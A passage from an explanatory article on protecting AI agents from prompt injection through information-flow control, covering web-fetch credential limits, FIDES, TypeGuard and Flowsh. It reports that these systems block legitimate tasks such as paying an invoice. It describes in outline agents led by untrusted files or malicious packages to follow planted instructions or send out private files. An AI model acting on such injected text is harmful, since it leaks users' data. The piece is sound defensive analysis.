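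Anthropic has since added protections to its web fetch tool. According to the Chinese edition of its November 2026 documentation, *網頁擷取工具*, the tool will not fetch addresses that seem to contain a password or key, unless that credential was in the developer's instructions or the user's message. Developers can also exclude any of the permitted sources of addresses, or limit the tool to approved domains. The domain limit is the stronger protection if none of the approved domains offers a way to pass data on.

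The rule covers only this one tool. If a coding agent can also run commands with network access, those commands need their own limits.

### Who writes the rules, and which tasks they block

Someone has to label each source of data and write a policy for each tool. Existing records can supply some of the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled an e-mail's readers as its sender and recipients, and mail servers can often verify the sender's address. Other labels require judgement. A colleague's report may be trustworthy, but not if it includes a paragraph copied from a customer's e-mail.

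A wrong label does harm every time it applies, like the faulty rule in Cowork's filter. Even the proof by Garby and colleagues holds only if the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put a check on every tool that could do damage. Makers of widely used office software could do much of this work once for all their customers, but a company's staff would still have to label its own tools.

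The other common objection is that these systems block useful work. Costa and colleagues found that most of the tasks FIDES failed were ones it was meant to block. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. TypeGuard, a similar system that Garby and colleagues discuss, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, according to its makers, who said many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

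A low completion rate therefore partly reflects how many tasks require an agent to follow instructions from untrusted sources. Refusing these tasks is still a problem for users when the task is as ordinary as paying an invoice. The agent can ask the user for approval instead, but this brings back approval fatigue, so much of the practical value of information-flow control depends on how rarely it requires approval.

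### Agents that run arbitrary programs

CaMeL and FIDES work best with tools whose effects are predictable, such as one that sends an e-mail. They work less well with coding agents, which run commands, because a policy cannot determine from a command alone which files the resulting programs will read or which servers they will contact.

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Flowsh to deal with this. It watches what a command does and applies the policy to its effects:

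- It runs the command in a sandbox and records which files the command and its programs read. Their labels combine into one label for the whole command.
- All network traffic goes through a proxy, which checks that label before it forwards a request. It holds back any request that breaks the policy, and the agent can ask the user for permission to try again.
- It keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command finishes. It then applies them if the policy allows it or the user approves, and otherwise discards them.
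- It stores labels with the files, so a secret that one command saves is still secret when another command reads it next week.

This would help with the disguised malicious package that made Willison doubt auto mode. Flowsh could let the package's code start and still stop it from sending private files to a server that isn't allowed to receive them.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh produced 5.8 times fewer approval requests per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it produced 22.5 times fewer requests, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

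The comparison favours Flowsh because the sandbox had to ask the user to approve every action it could not guarantee to be safe. Most developers accept the risk instead of requiring this, so they might see more approval prompts after switching to Flowsh. A coding agent working on a private project soon has both private code and strangers' text in its conversation, after which Flowsh would probably have to ask the user to approve most requests to public sites.

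In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 prompt injection attacks succeeded, even when the researchers assumed the attacker fully controlled the model's output. Nineteen attempts alone cannot rule out a success rate as high as 15%. The mechanism is stronger evidence because it does not rely on the model's judgement, though it does require correct labels and the monitor tracking everything a program reads.

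### Why the provider still sees the data

All these designs treat the model as a trusted part of the agent. CaMeL's quarantined model has to read the meeting notes to summarise them, so if the model is remote, the notes go to its provider. Costa et al. and Kim et al. both assume that attackers cannot see requests to the model or its replies, and that nobody tampers with the replies. Their systems therefore do not remove the need for a direct connection to the provider.

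The product rules also require users to trust the provider with their data. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT conversations still go to OpenAI, and the setting does not change whether OpenAI may train on them. Anthropic receives everything Claude reads with the web-fetch tool.

Information-flow control could in principle treat the model provider as another recipient of data. FIDES checks its policies before tool calls but not before requests to the model, which its designers regard as harmless. They note that it could check those requests too. A policy could then stop a secret file from going to a remote model, but that model could no longer work on the file's contents. CaMeL's use of two models offers a partial solution, because the planning model mainly needs the user's request. A company could use a remote model for planning and run the quarantined model, which reads the data, on its own machines,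 provided the local model was good enough at reading.
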